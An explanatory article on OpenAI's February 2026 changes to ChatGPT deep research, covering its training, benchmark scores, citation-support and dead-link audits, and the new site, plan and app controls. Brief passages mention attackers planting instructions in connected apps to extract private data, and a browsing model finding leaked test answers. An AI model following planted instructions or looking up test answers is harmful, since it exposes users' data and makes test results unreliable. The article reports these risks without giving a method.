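# The February 2026 update to ChatGPT's deep research and GPT-5.2 Instant

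## What deep research and the Instant model are

On 10 February 2026, OpenAI released two updates to its chatbot, ChatGPT. The larger one changed deep research, a tool that searches the web for several minutes and returns a long report with citations. Users could now direct it to particular websites and a wider set of linked services, edit its plan before it started, redirect it partway and read the report in a full-screen view. The tool also moved to a newer model, GPT-5.2. The smaller update was to GPT-5.2 Instant, ChatGPT's everyday model. OpenAI promised that its answers would have a more measured tone and put the most important information nearer the top.

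### The models behind ChatGPT

A language model is a program that has learned to continue text. During training it predicts the next word across a huge amount of writing, and so learns grammar and many facts. Its knowledge stops at some date, which for GPT-5.2 was August 2025. When asked about anything later, the model has to search the web, report that it lacks the information, or guess.

A reasoning model has had further training to work through intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's first reasoning model was o1. The steps take time and help most where a first guess tends to be wrong, as in mathematics or programming.

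An agent is a model that chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as searches, to reach a goal, without following a script written in advance. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing deep research* (2025), includes a log of one run. The task was to find the article in the 2012 conference proceedings in *Scientific Reports* that did not mention plasmons (a phenomenon in the optics of metals) and name the nano-compound it studied. The model searched, tried the journal's filters, reached a page that seemed to block it, considered using a cached copy, narrowed the field to four papers and began ruling out the ones on plasmonics. Each step depended on what the previous one had found. OpenAI cut the final answer from the log because the question belongs to a public test, so readers can't tell whether the model got it right.

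In early 2026 ChatGPT offered GPT-5.2 in three versions. OpenAI, in *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), recommended Instant for everyday work such as looking things up, how-to questions, technical writing and translation. Thinking was the slower reasoning version, for code, long documents, step-by-step mathematics and planning. Pro was for difficult questions "where a higher-quality answer is worth the wait". In late 2026 ChatGPT still has these three versions, with newer models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, the GPT-6.2 update covers Instant and Thinking, while Pro still runs on GPT-6 Pro.

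When GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December 2025, OpenAI also stopped ChatGPT from automatically switching to Thinking for harder questions on its two cheapest tiers. Free users now got Instant unless they picked Thinking themselves. Most people never open the model menu, so a change in Instant's manner affected many people who had never chosen a model.

Deep research is a tool that the user switches on from a menu, rather than a fourth version, and OpenAI can change the model it runs on. Until February 2026 it ran on o3 and o4-mini, two older reasoning models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Deep Research now runs on GPT-5.2*.

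### One question, three kinds of answer

OpenAI's launch announcement shows how an ordinary chat model and deep research answered the same question. The user wants to launch an iPhone translation app and asks about the ten largest developed economies and the ten largest developing ones. For each, the user wants iPhone and Android adoption, the share of people who want to learn another language, and the change in mobile penetration over ten years. The user asks for the data in a table, with advice on which markets to target among those where ChatGPT is active.

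The ordinary answer came from GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI recommended at the time for real-time conversation. Its answers start to appear within seconds. GPT-4o opened with a warning about data limitations and listed the twenty countries by name. It then gave a few figures for the worldwide split between Android and iPhone, the iPhone's share in the United States, and American smartphone ownership in 2011 and 2024, but no table. For language learning, it reported that percentages were "not readily available" and instead offered the download count of Duolingo, a language app. It also recommended China, although the user had asked it to avoid countries where ChatGPT is not officially available.

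A web search is the middle option. OpenAI did not include one in the demonstration, but its later guide, *Research with ChatGPT* (2026), describes a search as giving a short answer with links, typically in a few seconds. The guide recommends search for a single fact, such as the attendance at the last summer Olympics, and deep research for an open question, such as what drives attendance at large sporting events. In the translation app example, a search would work well for one cell of the table, such as the iPhone's share in Japan. The full table has twenty countries and four columns of data, so filling it this way would probably take dozens of searches, and the user would still have to reconcile the results by hand.

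Even a quick search improves accuracy. In a test on anonymised ChatGPT questions, OpenAI found that 88.0% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's answers were free of errors without search and 93.9% with it, so search roughly halved the share of answers containing errors. However, other models checked the answers, and OpenAI acknowledges that they also make errors.

A deep research run takes between 5 and 30 minutes, and the user can leave and wait for a notification. In the demonstration, deep research returned the table with an entry for every country, a note on sources (market trackers such as StatCounter, surveys by Eurobarometer and others), and a ranked recommendation that put Japan, the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia first, and Mexico and Brazil later. It flagged China as a market where ChatGPT was restricted. For someone planning a launch, this is far better than the GPT-4o answer.

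The table is also less reliable than it looks. OpenAI praised its "country-specific data", but Germany, France and Italy all have the same figure for interest in a new language. That figure, 86%, is the share of Europeans who think everyone should speak at least one foreign language, not the share of people in each country who want to learn one. Canada's 2023 smartphone figure is an estimate that assumes Canada is probably similar to the United States. The labels make this reasonably clear to readers who check them. But for interest in a new language, GPT-4o's statement that it had no good percentages was arguably more accurate than a filled-in column.

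The choice between search, ordinary chat and deep research depends partly on time and partly on how many sources the question needs. OpenAI's help page, *Deep research in ChatGPT*, recommends search or ordinary chat for urgent questions, and deep research for questions that require combining many sources, especially when the user wants to control which ones.

### What a citation is, and two ways to check it

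A citation in a deep research report links a sentence or passage to the page that is supposed to support it. OpenAI promises citations or source links in every report so that users can verify the information. But "verify" can mean two quite different things, and much of the argument about these reports depends on which meaning people have in mind.

Link validity is whether the cited web address opens. Citation support is whether the page behind it backs the specific claim. In an invented example, a report states that 80% of Canadians owned a smartphone in 2023 and links to a statistics office's page about phone ownership in Canada. The link is valid because the page opens, but the citation doesn't support the claim because the page covers 2020 and doesn't contain the number 80. In a way, this failure is worse than a dead link, which would at least put readers on guard, because a reader who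 sees an official page on the right subject and closes the tab will be more confident in the claim than before.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) describe a citation test they built at the accounting firm PwC. For each citation, they checked whether the link opened, whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the claim's facts, numbers and dates. A citation failed the last check if the page contradicted the claim, didn't address it or left it uncertain. When GPT-5.2 wrote the reports, 98.3% of links worked and 92.3% led to a relevant page, but only 58.8% of citations passed the check on facts. They ran GPT-5.2 inside their own research agent, so 58.8% is not a score for ChatGPT's deep research. However, the choice of agent alone is unlikely to explain the gap of nearly forty points between working links and supported claims.

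When a link fails to open, the page may have moved, sit behind a paywall, or never have existed. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) focuses on the last case. It points out that existing tests of deep research tools score the quality of the report and the support for its claims, but don't check whether the cited addresses exist. When a company or newspaper quotes a figure for "citation accuracy", it is therefore worth checking which of these was measured.

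An invented address is a hallucination, a false statement or made-up source that a model presents as real. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes asking a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Kalai, one of the researchers who wrote the paper. The chatbot gave three different titles, all wrong. It also gave three wrong dates for his birthday. A model trained to predict words stops making spelling mistakes as it grows because spelling follows patterns, but it has no pattern from which to predict a stranger's birthday.

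Most tests also reward guessing, since a blank answer scores zero and a guess is sometimes right. OpenAI's figures for SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, show how much this can matter. The older o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. A newer small model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. A ranking based only on right answers would put o4-mini first, even though it was wrong nearly three times as often.

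Searching the web gives a model real text to work from, which should reduce hallucination, but the model can still misread a page or attach a claim to the wrong one. Press accounts have sometimes made the process sound more reliable than that. MacRumors (2026), for example, wrote that deep research "cross-checks claims" before it writes the answer. *Deep research* (2025), a guide from OpenAI Academy, is more careful. It says that citations help users trace a claim, but that they should still review the sources, especially for important decisions or anything they plan to publish.

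### Connected apps and subscription plans

Deep research can use connected apps to read sources that aren't on the public web. A connected app is an outside service, such as Google Drive (file storage) or Slack (workplace messaging), that the user or an administrator has linked to ChatGPT. Some apps can also take actions in the linked service, as OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* explains, but deep research only reads from them. OpenAI called connected apps "connectors" until 18 December 2025, and older articles use that name.

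The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a common standard for linking models to outside data and tools. Anthropic, a rival AI company, compares it to a USB-C port, which connects many devices with one type of plug. OpenAI built its system for making ChatGPT apps on the same standard, which is why, in its note on the February update, it describes connecting deep research to "any MCP or app". In principle, a company can add an MCP connection to its own database and have deep research read from it, without waiting for OpenAI to support that database.

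What users got, and when, depended on their subscription. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (2026) lists the personal plans in January 2026, at US prices, as Free, Go at $8 a month, Plus at $20 and Pro at $200. Go allowed more use of GPT-5.2 Instant, Plus added wider access to Thinking, and Pro gave full access to the GPT-5.2 Pro model. "Pro" is therefore the name of both a plan and a model. Business and Enterprise were for organisations, and Edu was for educational institutions. Enterprise and Edu administrators decide which members can use deep research.

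Plus and Pro subscribers got the new deep research on 10 February, and Free and Go users were due to get it in the following days. OpenAI did not announce a staged rollout for the Instant update, which applied to both ChatGPT and the API, the interface developers use to build the model into their own software.

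## The first version of deep research, February 2025 to January 2026

OpenAI released deep research on 2 February 2025, at first only to subscribers on Pro, its most expensive personal plan. Over the next year it extended the tool to everyone else, added a cheaper fallback model and linked it to outside services. The basic design stayed the same, with the user writing a request, waiting, and getting a long report in the chat.

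### How OpenAI trained it

The tool ran on an early version of o3, a reasoning model OpenAI had not yet released, adapted for browsing the web and analysing data. OpenAI trained it with "end-to-end reinforcement learning". In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the result, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. "End-to-end" means, roughly, that the training covered whole runs, from the first search to the finished answer, rather than teaching searching and writing as separate skills. The model learned habits that led to better answers, such as trying another search when a page failed to load, without anyone writing rules for them.

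OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the tool's safety document, describes the model's training in more detail. OpenAI built new sets of browsing tasks. Some had one correct answer, and others were open-ended, with a rubric listing what a good response should contain. Another reasoning model graded each response against the answer or the rubric. Through these tasks the model learned to search, click, scroll, read files and write Python programs. The programs ran in a sealed environment without internet access, so the model could calculate with data it had found but couldn't use code to fetch more. In one of OpenAI's examples, the task is to find the average rainfall across California, Washington and Oregon in July 2023. The model would look up the figures on the web and then average them with a few lines of code.

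OpenAI does not say whether the grader opened the pages a report cited. A grader that read only the report couldn't tell whether those pages supported its claims or only appeared to.

Before a run began, ChatGPT often asked the user a few clarifying questions. In OpenAI's developer guide, clarifying and rewriting the request are optional steps before the research model starts work. During the run, a sidebar listed the steps taken and the sources used. A smaller model, o3-mini, wrote this list by summarising o3's reasoning.

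### One run, step by step

The *Scientific Reports* question about plasmons comes from GAIA, a public test of AI assistants. The part of the log that OpenAI published contains nine searches and ten page visits.

The model began by restating the task and guessing that the compound might be silver or graphene. It first searched for "Scientific Reports 2012 nanoparticle", which left out the most useful clue, the conference proceedings. It then looked at the search filters on the journal's website and briefly pursued an article on carbon nanoparticles in food caramels. A search result called "2D quasiperiodic plasmonic crystals" put it on track, because it seemed to belong to a category for conference proceedings.

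The next page seemed to block the model, so it searched for specific phrases instead. It then reported that there were four conference papers from 2012, some of which mentioned plasmonics.

At this stage the model still lacked the details of all four papers. It inferred that they probably came from the 2012 spring meeting of the European Materials Research Society, opened a page about the meeting, and found what looked like a collection of four articles. It identified a second plasmonic paper, on "layered plasmonic cloaks", and tried the 2012 news archive of a metamaterials laboratory. In the last part of the published log, it searched by website and by author and considered possible subjects for the missing article, including graphene and functional oxides. The log ends before the model settles on one.

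The recovery from the blocked page is impressive, and a program with a fixed list of steps would probably have failed there. But the run was inefficient. Before its fifth action, the model had found that there were four papers, and fifteen actions later it was still searching for the right one. Someone who could open the journal's list of proceedings would probably have finished in a few minutes.

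A second log in the same announcement includes a step that could lead to citation errors. A chemist had asked how mixtures of gases dissolve in glassy polymers, and OpenAI put the time saved at four hours. When a page in a university repository looked unlikely to display properly, the model turned to another search result because its snippet, the short extract under the link, described the theory it needed. Snippets are useful for finding sources but a poor basis for citing them, since the rest of the page may qualify the claim or concern something else. The log doesn't show whether that happened here.

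### The launch scores

OpenAI led its announcement with two test results. One was on Humanity's Last Exam, which has more than 3,000 expert-level questions, multiple choice or short answer, in over 100 subjects from rocket science to classics. Deep research got 26.6% right. OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o1 got 9.1%, and the best of the other models listed, a version of o3-mini tested only on the questions without images, got 13.0%. In its table, OpenAI notes that deep research used web browsing and Python but includes no such note for the other models, so the improvement combines the effects of a newer model, new training and the ability to look things up.

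GAIA is a benchmark of practical questions at three levels of difficulty, which can require reasoning, browsing the web, using other tools and understanding images. Deep research scored 67.36% with one attempt at each question and 72.57% with 64 attempts combined.

| GAIA score (%) | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous best system | 67.92 | 67.44 | 42.31 | 63.64 |
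| Deep research, one attempt | 74.29 | 69.06 | 47.60 | 67.36 |
| Deep research, 64 attempts combined | 78.66 | 73.21 | 58.03 | 72.57 |

Combining attempts means taking the answer that the most runs gave. This helped most at the hardest level, where it added more than ten points, so the model's most common answer to some of those questions was right even though many single runs missed it. A ChatGPT user got a single run, so the lower figure is closer to what they experienced.

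A web-browsing model can also cheat on a public test by looking up the answers. OpenAI found that the GAIA answers had leaked widely online and blocked several websites or addresses to keep the model from finding them. It didn't name the sites or give a score without the block, so it's hard to judge how much the leak could still have raised the model's score.

Neither test involves writing a report. Both headline scores measured what *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* calls "deep search", where success means matching a known answer. The October 2026 study, which still uses GAIA, separates this from "deep research", where a report has to be thorough, insightful, on topic and accurately cited.

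To assess longer work, OpenAI used an internal evaluation in which experts judged that the tool had automated hours of difficult investigation. But the model evidently failed most of the tasks, since the vertical axes for the pass rate end at 20% in one chart and 25% in two others. The pass rate rose as OpenAI allowed more tool calls, such as searches and page visits, which supports the decision to let runs go on for many minutes. It also correlated more closely with a task's estimated economic value than with the hours a person would need, so a task that was quick for a person wasn't necessarily easy for the tool.

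### What OpenAI warned about

OpenAI acknowledged that deep research could invent facts or draw wrong inferences, although it did so less often than existing ChatGPT models in internal tests. It might also fail to tell authoritative information from rumours, and it often failed to convey how uncertain it was. OpenAI also expected reports and citations to contain small formatting errors and some runs to start slowly.

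According to the system card, deep research correctly answered 86% of the questions in PersonQA, a set of factual questions about people, and hallucinated on 13%. GPT-4o got 50% right and hallucinated on 30%. OpenAI thinks the 13% figure overstates deep research's hallucination rate because some of the test's answers were out of date. For example, the model might correctly list more of a famous person's children than the answer key did.

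The problem with uncertainty shows up in OpenAI's results on BBQ, a test for social stereotypes. Some BBQ questions deliberately leave out the information needed to answer, so the right response is "unknown". Deep research got 63% of these right, compared with 97% for GPT-4o and 96% for o1. On questions with a clear answer, it got 95%. OpenAI presents this as a result about bias, and notes that choosing "unknown" less often doesn't necessarily mean stereotyping more. For someone commissioning research, the more useful lesson is that the model often answered when it should have said the evidence didn't settle the question.

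The programmer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out a weakness that OpenAI hadn't listed. In *Deep research System Card*, he wrote that checking references catches most hallucinations but can't easily reveal "misinformation by omission". If a crucial document never appears in the search results, the report will leave it out, though every link in the report may still be sound. Willison still thought deep research was the best tool of its kind he had tried.

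### Limits, connectors and agent mode

Long runs need a lot of computing power, so OpenAI limited them. Pro users started with up to 100 a month. Plus subscribers first got access on 25 February 2025, with 10 a month. Willison gives the Pro allowance at that point as 120, while Engadget's *OpenAI's Deep Research tool is coming to free accounts* gives it as 125 before the next change.

That change came on 24 April. OpenAI raised the monthly allowance to 250 runs for Pro and 25 for Plus, workplace and university plans, and gave free users 5. To limit the cost, it introduced a lightweight version that ran on o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model. ChatGPT switched subscribers to this version automatically once they had used up their runs on the full one, so one person could get reports from two different models in the same month.

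OpenAI said the lightweight version was nearly as intelligent as the full version and typically wrote shorter responses. On BrowseComp, a test of web browsing, the full version scored 51.5% and the lightweight version 45.6%, according to a chart reproduced in The Decoder's *Deep research feature now available to free ChatGPT users*. In the same chart, o3 scored 49.7% and o4-mini 28.3% when given only browsing and Python. Turning o4-mini into a research model seems to have helped it a great deal, while the full version scored only slightly higher than o3 with the same tools. The comparison with o3 is imperfect, though, because deep research ran on an early version of that model.

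OpenAI next added connectors, its name at the time for connected apps. The first was for GitHub, where programmers store and share code, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Adds GitHub Connector to ChatGPT’s Deep-Research Tool for Code Analysis*. The connector was in beta. Code repositories could take about five minutes to appear, and private ones might need new permissions, according to Neowin's *OpenAI launches GitHub "connector" for ChatGPT Deep Research to answer questions*. Users also couldn't search for an individual file by name.

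By 4 June the list had grown to eleven services, including Google Drive, Gmail, Outlook, SharePoint, Dropbox and Teams, according to a copy of OpenAI's release note in devicebase's *Connectors in beta for deep research (Plus, Pro, Team, Enterprise, Edu)* (2025). A single report could now combine a company's internal files with the public web, which made the tool more useful at work but also gave attackers a way to reach private data through planted instructions. Workplace and university customers got the connectors worldwide, while Plus and Pro users got them only outside Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. In the same note, OpenAI announced custom connectors through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which it extended to "any MCP or app" in February 2026.

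On 17 July OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which could operate a visual browser, and recommended its "agent mode" for deeper or broader research. The original deep research stayed in the tools menu, so users could ask for a cited report from either tool.

None of these changes dealt with two drawbacks of the original design. The first was that users couldn't redirect a run. If someone asked about grants for electric vans without specifying British ones, and the sidebar filled up with American programmes, they had to wait for the wrong report or start again, which was annoying with a limit of 25 runs a month. ChatGPT's clarifying questions at the beginning helped only with predictable misunderstandings.

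The second drawback was that the report arrived as a message in the chat. Reports were very long, averaging about 142 statements each in an August 2025 audit discussed below. A reader who asked a follow-up question had to scroll back through the report to compare the reply with the original. The February 2026 update addressed both problems with mid-run steering and the full-screen view.

### How often the cited pages supported the claims

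OpenAI promoted the citations as the reason to trust these reports, and two groups of researchers tested whether the cited pages backed them up.

In *DeepResearch Bench*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave four companies' research tools the same 100 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English. To make the mix of topics realistic, they started with 96,147 questions that people had put to a chatbot with web search and kept the 44,019 that called for several rounds of searching and a report. Experts with more than five years' experience then wrote the tasks, which were divided among 22 fields in the same proportions as those questions.

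The citation check used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model paired each cited statement in a report with its link, keeping only one statement when several made the same point from the same page. A separate program fetched the page's text, and the model judged whether it gave enough evidence for the statement. Du and colleagues calculated the share of supported pairs in each report and averaged the shares across all tasks.

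OpenAI's deep research scored 77.96%, the lowest of the four tools. Google's Gemini scored 81.44%, Grok 83.59% and Perplexity 90.24%. OpenAI's reports averaged 40.79 supported citations, which implies about 52 cited claims per report, of which about 11 or 12 weren't supported by the linked page.

Du and colleagues compared the judge with human decisions on 100 pairs. It agreed with 96% of the human "support" decisions and 92% of the "not support" decisions. If those error rates held for OpenAI's reports, a true accuracy of about 79.5% would produce the measured 78%. That is a correction of only about 1.5 percentage points, although a sample of 100 leaves room for a larger one.

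Long reports with many citations can still be accurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an ordinary model with a search tool, averaged 32 supported citations per task at 93.68% accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-4o with search reached 88.41% accuracy, but averaged fewer than five supported citations per task.

The same benchmark scored the reports for quality, including coverage, depth and readability. OpenAI's tool came second with 46.98, behind Gemini's 48.88, on a scale where 50 would mean equal to a reference report. The reference reports came from Gemini's research tool and the judge was another Gemini model, so the narrow gap between the two may not mean much. It is more striking that OpenAI's tool ranked last for citation accuracy despite its second place for quality.

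Du and colleagues collected OpenAI's reports between 1 April and 8 May 2025. OpenAI introduced the o4-mini fallback on 24 April, so the smaller model may have written some of the reports they tested.

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited AI search and research tools with 303 questions. Of these, 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology, and 168 were debate questions that leaned towards one side, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" The results date from 27 August 2025. The audit labels OpenAI's tool "GPT-5 Deep Research", but OpenAI was still running deep research on o3 and o4-mini. The label probably reflects the main ChatGPT model at the time.

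The audit put citation accuracy at 79.1%, very close to the earlier figure. It also found that 12.5% of relevant statements were not supported by any source listed in the report, including sources cited elsewhere. That is lower than the 20.9% of citations that failed, which suggests that some failures were misplaced links, where the report listed a supporting source but attached it to the wrong sentence.

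On debate questions, 54.7% of the answers were one-sided. The test was lenient, since an answer counted as balanced if it had just one statement for the user's position and one against. In one example, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked why we should ban bottled water and then why we should not. Each report largely argued the side its question took. The second played down the environmental harm and stressed jobs, tax revenue and unsafe tap water. Even if all its citations were accurate, the reader would have seen mostly one side, a problem similar to the omissions Willison worried about.

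OpenAI's tool did better than most of its rivals in the audit. Its citation accuracy was the highest of the research tools tested, and far above the 31.4% for ChatGPT's ordinary web search. In DeepResearch Bench, however, OpenAI's search models beat its research tool. Different methods may explain the conflict. DeepResearch Bench tested the search models with a setting for extensive searching, while the audit collected answers from the public website, and the two studies counted citations differently.

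The audit's numbers deserve less weight than those from DeepResearch Bench. Its judge's ratings of whether a source supported a statement had a 0.62 correlation with those of human annotators, which Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call moderate. They left out the roughly 15% of pages they couldn't read. Gemini's citation accuracy is 50.3% in their table but 40.3% in their text. Three different measures for OpenAI's tool are all exactly 87.5%, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. Still, two teams with different questions and judges both found that roughly one citation in five failed.

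### Dead links and invented links

Both of those tests concern citation support. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, by Delip Rao and two colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania, examines whether the links open at all. They used the stored reports from DeepResearch Bench rather than running the tools again, extracted the links and had a program try to open each one. If a link failed, they looked it up in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They called the link "stale" if the archive had a copy and "hallucinated" if it had none.

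OpenAI's 100 reports contained 4,121 links, an average of 41.2 each. Of these links, 10.1% were dead, with 6.6% having an archived copy and 3.5% having no archive record. A typical report had about four dead links, one or two of them with no archive record. If the unarchived links were spread randomly, about three in four reports would contain at least one. They probably cluster in certain subjects, so more reports would have none and others would have several.

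The links were also months old when Rao and colleagues tested them, and some of the dead ones must have worked on the day of the report. The 10.1% figure is therefore probably too high for a user who clicked straight away.

The study claims more broadly that deep research agents invent links more often than models with ordinary search, at 10.7% against 4.8%. This is misleading for OpenAI's tool because the 10.7% figure combines only two products, and nearly three-quarters of the links came from Gemini.

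| Tool | Links | Dead | No archive record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Both pooled | 15,430 | 16.2% | 10.7% |

The 10.7% figure mostly reflects Gemini, which accounts for about 1,500 of the roughly 1,650 links with no archive record, so it does not measure how often ChatGPT's deep research invents sources. OpenAI's rate was 3.5%, which is below the average for the search models and below the rates of all four OpenAI search models in the study, which ranged from 5.4% to 8.8%.

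Even 3.5% may overstate the share of invented links, because the method counts a real page as hallucinated if it went offline before the Wayback Machine saved a copy. Rao and colleagues describe their estimates as conservative lower bounds, but in the same footnote they concede that missing archive copies inflate the count. The method can also count an invented address as valid if it happens to lead to a working page, for instance on a site that redirects every unknown address to its homepage.

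About 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's tool had an archived copy. If the archive saved 65% of all pages that later went dead, the tool could have produced this result without inventing any links. The data can't rule this out, because nobody knows what share of these pages the archive saved.

The system card offers some support for the innocent explanation. OpenAI didn't allow deep research to construct or visit arbitrary web addresses, because attackers could use them to smuggle out private data. OpenAI doesn't say whether this restriction also applied to the links in deep research's reports. Rao and colleagues suggest that a restriction on those links might explain OpenAI's low rate, but they couldn't check.

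The definition works better for some other models. GPT-4o with search had about 34 dead links in the same study, and the archive had no copy of any of them. Gaps in the archive would be very unlikely to produce that result. GPT-4o probably invented many of those links, unless the lookup mishandled the way it formats addresses.

Some links in the "dead" column may also have been fine, because the program treated a failed connection as a dead link. When Rao and colleagues opened 65 such failures from a different set of questions in a browser, about half led to working sites, though some of those blocked access. A reader who hits a broken link in one of these reports should try it again, and then search for the page's title, before deciding that ChatGPT made it up.

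## The new controls of 10 February 2026

OpenAI described the changes to deep research in ChatGPT's release notes and in an update at the top of its 2025 launch post. In the release notes, it promised "more accurate, credible reports with greater control" and said users could choose which websites and apps deep research used, edit its plan, track its progress and change its direction mid-run. In the launch-post update, OpenAI left out plan editing but added that users could interrupt with follow-up prompts or new sources. The rollout began with Plus and Pro, ahead of Free and Go. The release notes give no date for the workplace and university plans.

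Neither text includes a test result or gives figures for the claim about accuracy. Anyone with an account could confirm the greater control by opening the menus.

Research prototypes had already offered similar controls. *Interaction as Intelligence* (2025) describes a research system with a pause button, and *Magentic-UI* (2025) presents an open-source Microsoft agent with editable plans. Experiments on such prototypes give some idea of whether the controls help, but none of those discussed here tested ChatGPT's version.

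### Choosing websites

By default, deep research can search the public web and read any files the user uploads. To change which websites it uses, the user opens the "Manage sites" panel and enters a list. OpenAI's help page describes two settings for that list. Site restriction limits the run's web research to the listed sites, while "Prioritize these sites" favours them but still lets ChatGPT search the rest of the web. The page doesn't specify how strongly it favours them.

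Suppose a pharmacist wants to know whether a certain sleeping pill makes falls more likely in people over 75, and uses site restriction to limit the research to the websites of the American, European and British medicines regulators. The report can then draw on prescribing information, safety notices and assessment reports, but it can't cite shops that sell rival remedies, law firms looking for clients, or anecdotes on forums. Deep research was known to have trouble telling authoritative information from rumours, and site restriction lets the user make much of that judgement before the run starts.

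The same setting would also exclude a large new study in a medical journal that found twice as many falls among people taking the pill. Regulators can take a long time to assess such a study and change their advice. A warning from the Canadian regulator would be missing too, because the pharmacist hadn't listed its website. The report might then state that there is no evidence of a higher risk, when deep research had only found none on three websites. This is the "misinformation by omission" that Simon Willison worried about in 2025, except that here the user's own settings cause it.

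With "Prioritize these sites", the run could find the journal study and the Canadian warning, but also the law firm, so the pharmacist would have to check sources from outside the list more carefully. Restriction is better for finding out what regulators currently advise, but the priority setting is safer for finding out whether the pill is dangerous, because the answer may depend on evidence that regulators haven't yet addressed.

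*Magentic-UI* handles this trade-off by letting users list the websites that the agent may visit and requiring the agent to ask for approval before it opens a page anywhere else. In the sleeping pill example, the pharmacist would get a request to open the journal article and could decide whether it looked reputable. OpenAI doesn't describe a similar approval step for deep research.

A trusted source doesn't help if the model misreads it. For example, regulators publish databases of suspected side effects. A model could find 400 reports of falls and write that the pill caused 400 falls, when each report shows only that someone suspected a link. It could also take a figure for one dose and apply it to another. In the PwC citation test, many of GPT-5.2's citations pointed to a relevant page but failed the check on facts, so a better list of websites would probably do little to prevent such errors.

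OpenAI doesn't mention a filter for publication dates in any of its descriptions of the update, so press claims of one are unconfirmed. Users who need recent material can specify a period in their request, as OpenAI recommends in its Academy guide, but this doesn't block older pages the way site restriction blocks other websites.

### Adding apps

Users can also add connected apps as sources. OpenAI's examples include document stores such as Google Drive and SharePoint, and paid financial databases such as FactSet and PitchBook. Deep research can only read what the user already has access to, so linking PitchBook presumably requires a PitchBook account.

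OpenAI has described the range of apps in several ways. The launch-post update said users could connect "any MCP or app", while the release notes of the same day mentioned only "a larger collection of connected apps". The later help page says all ChatGPT apps are compatible with deep research, but access to each app depends on the user's plan and workspace. The Academy guide, which OpenAI last updated in September 2026, refers to "any app with read access".

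These statements are compatible if "any" describes what the technology allows. The options a particular person sees in the menu can be much narrower. For example, an employee whose company has blocked Google Drive in ChatGPT can't use it in deep research either.

### Reviewing and editing the plan

After the user sends the request, ChatGPT proposes a research plan, sometimes with clarifying questions, and the user can edit the plan before the run starts. This should catch mistakes like the one in the electric van example, where the user wanted British grants and got American ones. The user would see the misunderstanding in a plan step such as "list federal and state incentives".

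Planning may be the most useful time to involve the user. *IDRBench* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 research requests from DeepResearch Bench, the benchmark used in the 2025 citation tests. A model shortened each request, omitting some detail, and the report originally paired with the request remained the target. Seven models then researched every shortened request twice, once on their own and once with up to five chances to ask for guidance: one during planning, three during research and one before writing. GPT-5.1 played the user and could see the target report, but was told to give only general preferences.

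Asking for guidance brought the reports closer to the target by an average of 6.39 points out of 100. Scores rose in 74.4% of cases and fell in 19.9%. GPT-5.1, the closest of the seven models to the one in ChatGPT, rose from 75.59 to 78.97 but did worse on 24 of its 100 tasks. Feng and colleagues also ran two of the models on 30 tasks with questions allowed at only one stage.

| When the model could ask | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
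|---|---|---|
| Never | 73.71 | 53.49 |
| Planning only | 75.78 | 62.31 |
| Research only | 75.27 | 57.69 |
| Before writing only | 74.26 | 55.18 |
| All three stages | 78.39 | 63.23 |

Asking questions only during planning gave Llama about 90% of the full improvement and Gemini about 44%, even though the research stage allowed three times as many chances to ask.

These scores measure how well a report fits what one user wanted, not whether its claims are true. The simulated user could also refer to a finished report, while real users often don't know what they want until they see some results. It is reassuring that the score still rose by 5.5 points when people answered the questions, compared with 7.2 for the simulated user on the same tasks, but this test involved only two people and ten tasks.

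In *IDRBench*, the user answered questions from the model, which were similar to ChatGPT's clarifying questions. Editing a plan directly is harder, and people can make a good plan worse. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people as they supervised an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making credit card payments. About half could edit the agent's plans.

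One plan combined two actions in one step, and the agent missed one of the transactions. Nobody succeeded at that task without editing the plan, while 10% to 13% succeeded when they could edit it. Three other plans were already perfect, and editing lowered the average quality of each. On one of these tasks, 89% to 95% of people succeeded when they couldn't edit the plan, compared with 75% to 82% when they could.

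Participants also had trouble recognising a bad plan. He and colleagues scored how well people's trust matched the quality of each plan. Every group averaged 0.27 or less out of 1 on the flawed plans and 0.75 or more on the perfect ones. Most people seem to have trusted the plan whether or not it was good. Being able to edit plans also made the work more mentally demanding and frustrating.

Mistakes in a research plan matter less than mistakes in a payment, because a report can still be useful if a step is missing. Much of the plan also depends on what the user cares about. Still, the experiment is a reason to edit ChatGPT's plan only to fix something specific, such as the wrong country or a missing source.

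*Cocoa* (2024) describes an experiment closer to real research. Sixteen doctoral and postdoctoral researchers worked on open questions from their own projects, once with an editable plan and once in an ordinary chat with the same underlying agent. They made 28 edits to 86 steps. They gave the plan version a median of 4 out of 5 for ease of steering and the chat version 3, but both got 3.5 for general usefulness. The study offers no evidence that the extra control led to more useful results, though with 16 people it could easily have missed a modest difference.

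*Cocoa*'s users could also correct the output of each step before the agent used it in the next. On average they deleted about one in six of the papers, authors and other items that the agent found. OpenAI doesn't describe an equivalent in deep research. Users can redirect a run but apparently can't remove a bad source from its working notes by hand.

### Watching a run

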